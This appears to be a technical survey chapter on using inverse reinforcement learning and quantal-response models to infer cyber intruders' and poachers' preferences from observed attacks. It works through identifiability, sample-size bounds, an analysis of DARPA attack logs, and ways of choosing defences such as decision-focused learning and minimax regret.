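| State | Action | Next state | Loot | Noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Copy files | Gone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User | Escalate to root | Root | 0 | 1 | −1 |
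| Root | Copy files | Gone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Root | Leave | Gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intruder puts a weight of 1 on loot and −1 on noise. In the basic version, every action succeeds and future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so only the total reward matters.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus what the next state is worth:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state)

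Root access is worth 3 to an intruder who plans perfectly, so escalating is worth −1 + 3 = 2, while copying files straight away is worth 1. The intruder therefore escalates, even though the immediate reward for escalating is 2 lower than for copying.

### Fitting rewards to whole attacks

Suppose the company has records of 100 intrusions. The intruder copied files immediately in 26 of them, escalated and then copied files in 70, and escalated and then left in 4.

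In feature matching, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, the defender first adds up the loot and noise along each path and averages these totals over the record, which gives 2.36 for loot and 0.74 for noise. It then guesses weights, calculates the best plan under them, compares that plan's totals with the averages and adjusts the weights. It repeats this until some plan, or a random mixture of plans, has the same averages as the record. Because the reward is linear, that plan or mixture has the same average reward as the real intruders, whatever their weights are. The defender can therefore imitate the intruders without knowing what they want. An intruder who never errs would use all three paths only if they were equally good, which here requires both weights to be zero.

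Maximum-entropy IRL, from Ziebart and colleagues, picks the most random distribution over paths that matches the averages. With β = 1, this gives

P(path) = exp(w · F(path)) / Σ exp(w · F(other path))

where F lists a path's feature totals and the sum runs over all possible paths. The likelihood of the record is the product of these probabilities. It is the logit formula again, with whole paths as the options, so the log-odds give two equations:

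2w₁ + w₂ = ln(70/26) = 0.99

3w₁ = ln(70/4) = 2.86

The estimates are w₁ = 0.95 and w₂ = −0.92, close to the true weights. The defender correctly infers that the intruders dislike the noise of escalating, even though 74 of the 100 escalated.

The path formula goes wrong when outcomes involve luck. Suppose escalation works only half the time, and a failed attempt ends the intrusion. The natural extension multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of the luck it needs. Paths with successful escalation then get so much weight that the formula implies a success rate of 95%, as if the intruder could choose its luck. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this error by applying the formula to one action at a time:

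P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q depends on the next state's value, V, so the calculation works backwards from the end of the attack. The likelihood is the product of P(a | s) over all recorded steps.

Bayesian IRL, from Ramachandran and Amir, also multiplies probabilities step by step, but each one is

exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, other action))

where Q\* is the value of an action if the attacker plans perfectly afterwards. The attacker in this model makes mistakes but doesn't expect to make any later. The defender multiplies the likelihood by a prior, its probability for each reward function before seeing the record. Suppose it considers the true weights and a more timid intruder, with a weight of −3 on noise, equally likely. Escalating has a probability of 73% under the true weights and 27% for the timid intruder. One intruder who escalates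 and then copies therefore raises the probability of the true weights from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%.

The table shows how often an intruder with the true weights would escalate under each model.

| How the attacker chooses | Basic example | Ten equally good databases at root | Escalation works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximum entropy over whole paths | 74% | 96% | 60% |
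| Maximum causal entropy | 74% | 96% | 38% |
| Bayesian IRL | 73% | 73% | 38% |

In the middle column, the intruder can copy any one of ten databases, each with loot of 3. Under the entropy models, adding options makes root access more attractive even if none of them is better than what was available before. Splitting a waterhole in two similarly raised its share of attacks in the logit.

Priors can also be less neutral than they look. A common choice is to treat every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. If the defender does this for the four rewards in the example, it has already assumed a 64% chance that a perfect planner would escalate, because root access offers two chances at a good reward and copying as a user offers one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this prior favours some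 plans over others in general, and constructs priors that make every plan equally likely at the start. The choice of prior could matter when the defender has seen only one intrusion, but would hardly matter after 100.

### Rewards that move between steps

An intruder's rewards, like those of the firms that Liu and Lin study, can move from one step to another without changing its behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described this in 1999 as potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

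γΦ(next state) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no choice affects, and that of the final state. In the example, let root have a potential of 2 and the other states 0. The reward for escalating rises from −1 to 1, and the rewards for copying and leaving at root fall to 1 and −2. The three paths still have totals of 1, 2 and −1.

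The same record therefore fits both an intruder who dislikes escalating but wants the files and one who enjoys escalating and cares less about the files. If the second intruder enjoys the attempt whether or not it works, a patch that makes half of all escalations fail would reduce escalation from 74% to 38% for the first intruder but only to 63% for the second.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how large this ambiguity is for an attacker who follows the causal-entropy model. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour and makes each state worth v(s):

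r(s, a) = (1/β) ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

In the example, setting v to 3.05 at root gives the original rewards, and setting it to 1.05 gives the rewards of the intruder who enjoys escalating. With S states and A actions in each, the reward function has SA unknown numbers. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they supply only S(A − 1) equations, which leaves one free number per state. A defender who models a server with 1,000 states therefore has 1,000 free numbers that no amount of data from that server can determine.

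### What a second environment reveals

A defender can resolve much of this by observing the same kind of attacker under changed conditions. The patch provides an example. If q is the chance that escalation works, the log-odds of escalating rather than copying as a user are

r(escalate) − r(copy) + q × V(root)

They are 1.049 before the patch and −0.476 after it. The difference, 1.525, is half the value of root access, so V(root) is 3.05, which rules out the intruder who enjoys escalating. The defender can then work out that copying at root is worth 3, leaving is worth 0, and escalating has an immediate reward 2 lower than copying as a user. With 100 intrusions before the patch and 100 after it, the standard error of V(root) would be about 0.6, small enough to distinguish 3.05 from 1.05.

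A difference in patience can help identify an attacker's rewards, just as a difference in environment can. An intruder with γ = 0.5 facing the unpatched server has the same log-odds as a patient one facing the patched server. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant under certain conditions. To use a difference in patience, though, the defender would need two attackers with the same rewards and would have to know both discount factors. A company probably doesn't know how impatient its intruders are, although it does know when it patched a server.

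Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ are the matrices of transition probabilities in environments 1 and 2. They then stack the results for all the actions. The reward function is unique up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2S − 1.

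The example needs a rank of 5 but has only 4, so the data don't determine how much the intruder likes having user access. No choice in the example affects that, so the shortfall does no harm here. Rolland and colleagues also give a test for whether rewards that fit two environments will predict the right behaviour in a third. Rewards can pass this test even when they are not unique.

If only the discount factor differs, the test depends on how differently the actions change the state. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank S − 1, where S is the number of states. The same condition makes a single environment sufficient when the reward depends only on the state.

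Some ambiguities about an attacker's preferences remain no matter how many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state that includes a variable that changes regardless of what the attacker does, such as the day of the week. An intruder may dislike weekdays, but its behaviour on the server will never show this because its actions cannot change the day. This preference matters only if the intruder can also decide when to start.

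Linear preferences make the problem easier because the reward function then has d unknown weights instead of SA unknown numbers. In the example, the defender recovered both weights from the basic record alone, without any patch. The shaped rewards fit that record just as well, but no pair of weights can produce them, because they make copying worth 1 both as a user and at root, where the loot is three times as large. The defender could therefore exclude them only by assuming linearity. If intruders don't value loot in proportion to the defender's measure of it, the defender may settle on the wrong explanation.

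A company with several servers also has to decide which ones to observe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner restricted to a fixed list of environments can repeatedly pick the one expected to give the most information, and needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. If the company has only estimated the transition probabilities, small errors can raise the rank of a matrix, so the rank tests may pass by accident. Rolland and colleagues provide a version that allows for these errors.

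### How many intrusions does it take?

How much data the defender needs depends on whether they want every reward function that fits the attacker's behavior or only a useful description of those functions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that finding the full set can require at least as many observations of the attacker as there are states, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

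The proof uses a simple case. Suppose an intruder lands on one of S machines and either copies files or leaves. The only feature is 1 for copying and 0 for leaving, and the intruder never makes mistakes. If it copies on every machine, any weight from 0 to 1 on that feature fits its behavior. If it copies on all but one, it must be indifferent between copying and leaving, so only a weight of 0 fits. The defender can't tell these two intruders apart until it has seen what happens on every machine, even if it can choose which machine to watch next. With a million machines, learning this single weight takes a million observations.

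The full set is so hard to learn because it excludes reward functions that nearly fit along with those that don't fit at all. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with someone who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The full set excludes both because neither makes the muffin the best choice, although the first clearly describes this person better.

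They propose measuring how much reward the observed behaviour gives up:

incompatibility of r = (best possible total under r) − (observed average total under r)

This is 0.01 for the first candidate and 1 for the second. A defender can test any candidate reward function and accept it if the incompatibility is below a threshold. To estimate the incompatibility of every linear reward function to within ε, with H steps per attack, the number of recorded attacks needed is at most of order

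H³d ln(1/δ) / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear. For a list of K candidate reward functions, order H² ln(K/δ)/ε² is enough. With ten steps, six features, rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 18,000 attacks for all linear reward functions and 760 for a list of 100. Even 760 is a lot of intrusions, but a company that wants to compare three or four theories about its attackers could manage with fewer.

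The defender also has to know the best possible total, which depends on what would have happened if the attacker had acted differently. Lazzati and colleagues prove that records can't reveal this if some actions never appear in them, however many attacks they contain. A company can fill the gap by testing those actions itself on its own servers.

The new target is easier partly because it requires less. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99 and the soup 1 is exactly as compatible as the one that ranks cake higher, so we can't use compatibility to predict what the person would eat if the muffins ran out.

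### Fast rates and the curvature of the objective

A defender who assumes that attackers follow the causal-entropy model can learn the weights themselves, and the number of intrusions again need not grow with the number of states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the estimate that minimises

L(w) = J(w) − w · F̄

where F̄ is the average of the feature totals in the record and J(w) is the highest average reward, including a bonus for randomness, that an attacker with weights w could achieve. The slope of L is zero when the model's feature totals match those in the record, so this is feature matching with an entropy bonus. In the basic example,

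J(w) = ln(exp(w₁) + exp(3w₁ + w₂) + exp(w₂))

with one term for each path. L is then the average negative log-likelihood, so minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood. This holds whenever outcomes involve no luck.

The curvature of L determines how precisely the defender can learn each combination of weights. Let K be the matrix of second derivatives of L at the true weights, and e the error in the estimate. If the model is right and outcomes involve no luck, then with probability 1 − δ and enough data, eᵀKe is at most of order

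d ln(1/δ) / (βN)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N², where N counts whole attacks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat d/(βN) by more than a constant factor. Earlier guarantees for IRL had errors that fell only as 1/√N, or required the record to cover every state. The new rate matches the one for logistic choices between two options, with a whole attack in place of each choice.

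With β = 1 and no luck, K is the covariance matrix of the feature totals across paths. In the example it is

| | Loot | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loot | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Noise | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The Fisher information matrix for one intrusion has eigenvalues 1.10 and 0.052. After 100 intrusions, the standard error is about 0.10 in the high-curvature direction and 0.44 in the low-curvature one. Moving along the low-curvature direction means lowering the noise weight by roughly 2.5 for each increase of 1 in the loot weight. If intruders always copied files after reaching root, every extra unit of noise would come with exactly two extra units of loot. Weights of (1, −1) and (2, −3) would then produce identical records, and one eigenvalue would be zero. The defender can separate the two weights only because about 3.5% of intruders reach root and then leave without copying files.

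Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a direction with zero curvature under one set of weights has zero curvature under every set. A defender can therefore use any guess at the weights to check whether its features are separable before recording any attacks. It can't know in advance how small the other eigenvalues will be, because they depend on the weights.

When luck affects how an attack unfolds, maximum likelihood and the objective L differ by a term that averages to zero over many attacks but not in any particular record. L still has no false minima. The maximum likelihood objective can have them, but it probably uses the data more efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical method has both advantages.

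This result doesn't contradict the requirement of S observations, because the two rest on different assumptions about mistakes. If an intruder copies files on 999 machines and leaves one alone, then under an exact theory, which allows no mistakes, the intruder must be indifferent between copying and not copying. Under the logit, the estimated weight on copying is ln 999, or 6.9, and the exception counts as a rare mistake. The defender needs much less data with the logit because it assumes a particular pattern of mistakes.

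### When the defender also moves

So far, only the intruder has made decisions. In a Markov game, both sides act at every step, and the next state depends on both actions. For example, an administrator might inspect the server or reset passwords while the intruder tries to escalate privileges. Liao and colleagues extend their method for zero-sum games to this case, assuming that both sides follow a quantal response equilibrium.

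1. For each state and step, estimate how often each side takes each action.
2. Solve the log-odds equations to find the value Q of each pair of actions.
3. Subtract the expected value of the next state from Q to get the reward.

The rewards at a given step are unique exactly when the rank condition for single-step games holds at that step and at every later one. Missing evidence about the end of an attack therefore makes the rewards at the beginning uncertain too. If the condition fails, the method again returns a set of possible rewards. The set's error falls at roughly the same 1/√N rate as in single-step games, but N is now the number of whole attacks observed.

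The guarantee requires every state to occur with probability at least C at every step, and it applies only when N, the number of observed attacks, is large enough. N must be at least ln(2HS/δ)/C². With 20 states, C can be at most 0.05, so for ten steps and δ = 0.05 the minimum is about 3,600 attacks. N must also meet a second minimum, which depends on the square of the rarest action's probability. With five actions on each side, and a probability of 5% for the rarest action on either side, that minimum is about 6 million attacks. As with other bounds of this kind, the method probably needs far fewer in practice.

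The coverage assumption is a more serious obstacle, because intrusions usually start in the same place. In the three-state example, no intruder has root access at the first step, so C is zero and the guarantee never applies. Liao and colleagues offer an alternative in which the action probabilities in all states share a few parameters, which the defender estimates by maximum likelihood. The estimates are accurate on average over the states that attacks reach. The method still assumes a zero-sum game, which fits an intruder who wants to cause damage better than one who wants data and doesn't care what the clean-up costs.

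### Six attacks in DARPA's logs

Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to records of real attacks. The data come from an exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams of testers simulated sophisticated attackers. Four of the six attacks were on a FreeBSD machine (the CADETS data) and two were on a Linux machine (the THEIA data).

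Much of the work was turning raw logs into decisions. An operating system records every time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts the network. Shinde and Doshi linked each attack's events into a graph of causes and effects, with between 824 and 196,502 nodes. They then searched each graph for patterns that match known attack techniques. For example, a privileged program running a file that came from the attacker counts as privilege escalation. This produced a sequence of 7 to 55 actions for each attack.

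Their decision process has eight actions. Its states record whether the attacker is active, what privileges it has, whether it has left evidence and whether it has contacted its control server. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, and each feature goes with one action:

| Feature | Action |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading tools |
| Attributability | Contacting a control server |
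| Sophistication | Breaking in directly with root access |
| Impact | Escalating privileges |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |
| Duration | Copying data out |

Shinde and Doshi used Bayesian IRL to find the most probable weights, then estimated the weights again with a maximum-likelihood method that doesn't need a model of the server. They compared the features that Bayesian IRL weighted most highly to reference labels based on each attack's storyline. The rank correlation measures how well the two IRL methods agree on the order of the six weights.

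| Attack | Actions | Reference labels | Features ranked highest | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | Sophistication, attributability, impact, discoverability | The same four and evasion | 0.94 |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | Attributability, discoverability | The same | 0.82 |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | Attributability, impact, discoverability, evasion | The same | 0.94 |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | Attributability, impact, discoverability | The same | 0.77 |
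| THEIA-1 | 12 | Attributability, impact, discoverability | The same | 0.94 |
| THEIA-2 | 11 | Attributability, impact, discoverability, evasion | The same | 0.94 |

The correlation of 0.77 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In CADETS-1, the extra feature looks like a labeling error, since the storyline includes deleting evidence. Shinde and Doshi conclude that IRL recovers attackers' preferences correctly, and that these preferences could help identify who was behind an attack.

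The agreement with the labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels and the estimates both come from the same sequence of actions. In all six attacks, the highest-ranked features are exactly those whose action appears in the attack. A defender could get the same list without IRL by noting which actions occurred. The rank correlations don't show that the estimates are correct either, because two methods that use the same actions and features can agree and both be wrong.

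The features also make it hard to tell whether an attacker likes an action or needs it. IRL can separate the two only if the reward function includes whatever the action is for. None of the six attackers copied data out, and no feature measures what root access makes possible, so the model mostly has to treat escalation as something the attacker values for its own sake. In the three-state example, a defender who left out loot and kept only noise would have estimated a weight of about +0.35 on noise, although the true weight is −1.

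Each estimate also rests on a single attack. With d = 6 and N = 1, the d/N rate gives no useful guarantee, and CADETS-2 has only seven actions from which to estimate six weights. A long attack such as CADETS-3 contains more information, but its 55 actions include many repeated attempts.

Testing the claim that preferences are stable enough to identify an attacker requires several attacks by the same group. The data may contain some, since CADETS-2, CADETS-3 and CADETS-4 all used the same two control-server addresses, and the two THEIA attacks shared another. The shared addresses could just reflect how DARPA set up the exercise. But if one team was behind each set of attacks, its estimated preferences were not stable, because evasion ranks among the top features in CADETS-3 but not in CADETS-2 or CADETS-4, and in THEIA-2 but not in THEIA-1. A better test would estimate the weights from some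 of a group's attacks and use them to predict its choices on a server where, for instance, the valuable files don't require root access.

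## Does a better estimate of the attacker give a better defence?

A defender who estimates the attacker's utilities accurately at every level of coverage will choose a nearly optimal defence. Accuracy on past attacks guarantees much less, because the new defence may use levels of coverage where the estimate is wrong. An estimate with large errors can still lead to the best defence if the errors don't affect which defence the defender chooses.

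### A guarantee on the defender's payoff

Suppose the attacker follows quantal response with β = 1, the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and every estimated utility is within ε of the true one at every coverage, with ε ≤ ¼. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a defender who picks the best defence according to these estimates loses at most 8ε compared with the truly best defence.

1. The estimated probability of an attack on target i is exp(û_i)/Σ exp(û_j), where û is the estimated utility. The numerator is off by a factor of at most exp(ε), and so is the denominator. The probability is therefore off by a factor between exp(−2ε) and exp(2ε), which for ε ≤ ¼ lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 4ε.

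2. The defender's expected payoff is Σ P_i v_i, where v_i is its payoff from an attack on target i. If each P_i changes by at most 4εP_i, the sum changes by at most 4ε.

3. Let V(p) be the true payoff of defence p and V̂(p) the predicted one. Let p\* be the truly best defence and p′ the one that looks best. Then

V(p\*) ≤ V̂(p\*) + 4ε ≤ V̂(p′) + 4ε ≤ V(p′) + 8ε

The middle inequality holds because p′ has the highest predicted payoff.

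The bound doesn't depend on the number of targets, but it is loose. At ε = ¼ it allows a loss of 2, the whole payoff scale. A tighter argument gives a bound of 2ε. For any group of targets, the log-odds of an attack on the group shift by at most 2ε, which changes the group's probability by at most ε/2. Since payoffs span a range of 2, the expected payoff changes by at most ε, and a defender who plans on the estimate loses at most twice that. To keep the loss below 0.1, the defender needs ε = 0.05 instead of 0.0125. The number of attacks needed grows as 1/ε², so the tighter bound requires only a sixteenth as many.

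### Records from the wrong defences

Sinha and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee because they start from average accuracy over the recorded defences. Let α be the fitted model's excess log-loss over the best model of the same form, κ that best model's excess over the true attack probabilities, and t the cube root of α + κ. For at least a fraction 1 − t of defences drawn from the same source as the records, the errors in the predicted attack probabilities add up to at most √2 t.

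The truly best defence, or the one the defender chooses, could fall within the badly predicted share. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for each of these two defences, more than a share t of the records come from defences within a small distance of it. At least one defence near each must then be well predicted, and because responses change smoothly, the prediction for the defence itself is nearly right. The defender's loss is at most 2√2 t plus a term proportional to that distance.

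Ignoring the distance, a loss of 0.28 requires t = 0.1, which means α + κ = 0.001. To halve the loss, the defender has to cut α + κ to an eighth of that value. If κ is zero and the number of attacks needed grows as 1/α², halving the loss takes 64 times as many attacks, compared with four times as many under the guarantee of Haghtalab and colleagues. If the model has the wrong form, κ stays above zero however many attacks the defender observes.

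The defender can check whether its records include defences like the one it has chosen. This is worth doing because choosing the defence with the highest predicted payoff often means choosing one whose payoff the model overestimates. The defender can't run the same check for the defence that is actually best, because it doesn't know which one that is.

In Sinha and colleagues' extreme case, every record comes from a single poor defence. Suppose the park with three sites has always split its patrol evenly and wants to intercept as many attacks as possible. With β = 1, about 59% of attacks go to A, 30% to B and 11% to C. These shares fit the true utilities, but they fit equally well an attacker who ignores the patrol and has fixed utilities of 1, 0.33 and −0.67.

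Park managers who assume the attacker is fearless will patrol A every day and expect to intercept 59% of attacks. The true attacker then goes to A only 9% of the time, so interceptions fall from 33% under the old patrol to 9%, even though the model had no error on the records.

### Accurate predictions and poor defences in an experiment

In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) used human players to test whether more accurate models lead to better defences. Players on Mechanical Turk travelled through a network from a starting point to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 and 8 points, while the defender checked some of the links. A player who used a checked link earned nothing for that round. Of 551 participants, 394 finished all 15 networks and avoided two test routes that the defender always guarded.

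The researchers divided the players into eight groups, each facing a different defence. One defence minimised the attacker's best expected gain without using any data. The others were based on quantal response, SUQR, and versions of SUQR with extra features such as route length. The researchers picked networks on which the models led to clearly different defences.

For each network, test set and measure of accuracy, they correlated the models' prediction errors with the payoffs that the models' defences earned against people. They call the share of these correlations below −0.7 "predictive reliability". A correlation that low means that smaller errors were strongly associated with higher payoffs.

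| Game | Measure of prediction error | Predictive reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security game, 24 targets | Largest error | 91% |
| Ordinary security game, 24 targets | Average error | 85% |
| Network game | Largest error | 23% |
| Network game | Largest error on popular routes | 24% |
| Network game | Average error on popular routes | 22% |

The contrast between the two games is smaller than it looks. The ordinary game had two models to compare, so every correlation was either 1 or −1, and chance alone would give a reliability of 50%. Each comparison in the network game had three to six models, so chance would give about 10%. Accuracy was therefore somewhat informative in both games, but in the network game, choosing the most accurate model would often have given the defender a poor defence.

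Ford and colleagues suggest that the result arose because attackers had little choice in some of the training data. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain it, since most models' errors had levelled off by the 33 observations used for training. By their count, the defence that ignored data offered 50 distinct combinations of reward and coverage among the routes across the 15 networks, while a SUQR-based defence offered 86. Models trained on attacks against the SUQR-based defence had about twice the predictive reliability, even though the training sets were roughly equal in size.

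The defence that ignored data tended to give all routes to the same destination equal coverage. In 11 of the 15 networks, players effectively had only three options, one for each destination, so their choices contained little information about how they would trade reward against risk under another defence. But Ford and colleagues compared only two training sets, which may have differed in other ways.

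### Equal errors with unequal costs

An estimate that is accurate overall can still have errors where they harm the defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and three targets that matter equally to the defender. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, gets nothing if caught, and always attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The best defence covers the targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and intercepts half of all attacks, provided that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

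An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to exactly this defence. An estimate of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 has errors a fifth as large, but it leads the defender to move some coverage to the third target, and interceptions fall to 44%. The cruder estimate does better here only by luck, because if the third target were worth slightly more than 0.2, the attacker would always go there and never meet a guard.

With two targets, the direction of the error matters. Suppose the attacker values them at 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the defender's expected loss if it loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, and if it loses whatever the attacker gains.

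| Estimated values | Target attacked | Loss if both targets cost 1 | Loss if the attacker's gain is the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (exact) | Tie | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | First | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Second | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The two wrong estimates have the same squared error. When both targets matter equally to the defender, underestimating the more attractive one is much safer, because the attacker then goes where most of the coverage is. When the defender loses what the attacker gains, overestimating that target is slightly better. A measure of accuracy that ignores the defender's payoffs can't distinguish between the two mistakes.

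### Training the model on the defender's payoff

Decision-focused learning, which Perrault and colleagues call game-focused learning, brings the defender's payoffs into the fitting. With maximum likelihood, planning starts only after the model has been fitted. In decision-focused learning, it is part of every training step:

1. Predict the attacker's behaviour from the targets' features, using the current weights.
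2. Compute the best defence against that prediction.
3. Estimate the payoff this defence would earn against the real attacker.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the payoff, and repeat.

The third step is difficult because the records cover only responses to the old defences. Perrault and colleagues assume SUQR and a known weight on coverage. They subtract the effect of the old coverage from the log-odds of the recorded attacks to get each target's attractiveness, then add the effect of the new coverage. The fourth step requires knowing how the best defence shifts when the prediction changes slightly. Standard software can compute this for a quadratic problem, so they approximate the planning problem near its solution with one.

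Decision-focused learning therefore doesn't solve the problem of having records from only one defence. If the defender mistakenly thinks that attackers ignore coverage, the third step will give a high score to patrolling A every day.

Perrault and colleagues compared decision-focused learning with maximum likelihood on Nguyen and colleagues' data from human players. Decision-focused learning had 2% to 20% higher log-loss on new games but usually gave the defender a better payoff. The largest improvements were 28% and 33% with 8 targets and 66% with 24. The 66% improvement, measured with one attack per training game, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). With 5 to 30 attacks per game, the improvements for 24 targets were clearly significant. Maximum likelihood did significantly better with 8 targets and five training games.

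Perrault and colleagues calculated these payoffs by fitting SUQR to the test games and treating the fitted model as the true attacker, so no person played against the new defences. In their simulations with known attackers, decision-focused learning made smaller errors on targets that contributed more to the defender's payoff and larger errors on the rest.

*Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to networks, where Ford and colleagues had found accuracy to be a poor guide to the quality of the defence. The simulated attacker decides at each junction where to go next, using a rule like SUQR, and a neural network estimates how attractive each junction is. Decision-focused training produced defences closer to the best possible than training for accuracy did. The gap was wider on larger networks and with noisier features.

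The method requires a lot of computation. The basic version could handle networks of only 40 junctions within 48 hours, and a version that updates a random subset of links at a time could handle 80. Training can also get stuck because the payoff has many local peaks. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by including the ordinary prediction loss at the start and then phasing it out, so even their method relied partly on predictive accuracy.

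Outside security, *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018) reports the same pattern. In a budget allocation task, the two decision-focused models had the largest squared errors but produced the best allocations.

### When maximum likelihood does as well or better

Decision-focused learning loses its advantage as data accumulate, if the model has the right form. In Perrault and colleagues' simulations with 50 training games and 8 targets, the difference was no longer significant at 12 attacks per game. With 24 targets, the difference had disappeared by 14 attacks per game. Maximum likelihood also did better when the targets had few features.

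*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves a stronger result for a broad class of planning problems. If the model can represent the truth and there are enough data, fitting the model first and planning afterwards gives lower regret than training it on payoffs. Maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data about the weights, while training on payoffs discards whatever doesn't affect the current decision.

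When the model of the attacker is wrong, the ranking reverses and training on the decision does better than maximum likelihood. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on the decision then reduces the two largest terms in the regret, although maximum likelihood can still be better if the model is nearly right. This is consistent with the experiments, in which maximum likelihood caught up against simulated attackers but not against the human players, whom SUQR describes imperfectly.

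*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) proves that the two-step approach loses nothing when the payoff is linear in the quantities being predicted, because only their averages then matter. If attackers ignored patrols, the share of attacks intercepted would be linear in the attack probabilities, and a park that knew the average probabilities could plan its patrols optimally. This condition fails when attackers react to patrols.

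A defender who has data on thousands of attacks, few features and a model that passes tests on new defences has little reason to give up maximum likelihood. The case for decision-focused learning is strongest when the defender has many features, data on only a few attacks and a trustworthy estimate of how attackers react to coverage.

### Planning when several utilities fit

Neither fitting method can separate utilities that fit the records equally well. In the park that always split its patrol evenly, the cautious attacker with the true utilities and the fearless one fit equally well, but the best patrols against them are very different. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four patrols would intercept, assuming β = 1. Regret is now the shortfall from the best patrol against each attacker.

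| Coverage of A, B, C | Cautious attacker | Fearless attacker | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 | 38% | 42% | 17 points |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9% | 59% | 29 points |
| 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 30% | 51% | 8 points |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 33% | 33% | 25 points |

The first patrol is best against the cautious attacker and the second against the fearless one. A worst-case defence maximises the lowest payoff over all the utilities that fit the observed choices. Here that is the first patrol, which intercepts at least 38% of attacks whoever the attacker is. A minimax-regret defence minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best response. Here that is the third patrol, which isn't the best response to either attacker but is never more than 8 points short.

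The worst-case rule suits a defender for whom a low interception rate would be disastrous. Its drawback is that the most dangerous attacker determines the plan, even when doing slightly worse against that attacker would mean doing much better against another. In this example, the third patrol has the further advantage of helping the defender tell the two attackers apart. The cautious one would go to A 24% of the time and the fearless one 59%, so 20 attacks would typically favour the right hypothesis by more than 200 to 1.

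Finding the minimax-regret defence takes more work when there are more than two candidates. De Nittis and Trovò describe an algorithm called ARROW for park managers who know only a range for each of the attacker's rewards and penalties. It starts with a short list of possible payoffs, finds the defence with the smallest maximum regret over the list, and searches the ranges for payoffs that would give this defence a higher regret. If it finds any, it adds them to the list and repeats.

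*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) generalises the approach to any use of an estimated reward function. The user specifies a loss for each combination of decision and true reward function, then picks the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the data. If the loss is the defender's regret, this is minimax regret. The chosen decision's worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose. For the even-split records and these two attackers, it is 8 points.

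The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one course of action is than another for a person whose rewards are unknown. It finds the largest difference, M, and the smallest, m, among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. It returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, so its error is at most (M − m)/2. When the algorithm has to estimate behaviour from samples, the number of recorded sequences needed to get within ε of this guarantee grows as 1/ε² and only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

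In one example, a simulated person has unknown preferences over three kinds of object on a road, and the Rob-ReL algorithm receives six pieces of evidence about them. Given that evidence, the difference in reward between two routes could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so it isn't clear which route the person prefers. Rob-ReL estimates the difference as 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence could give an error of up to 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

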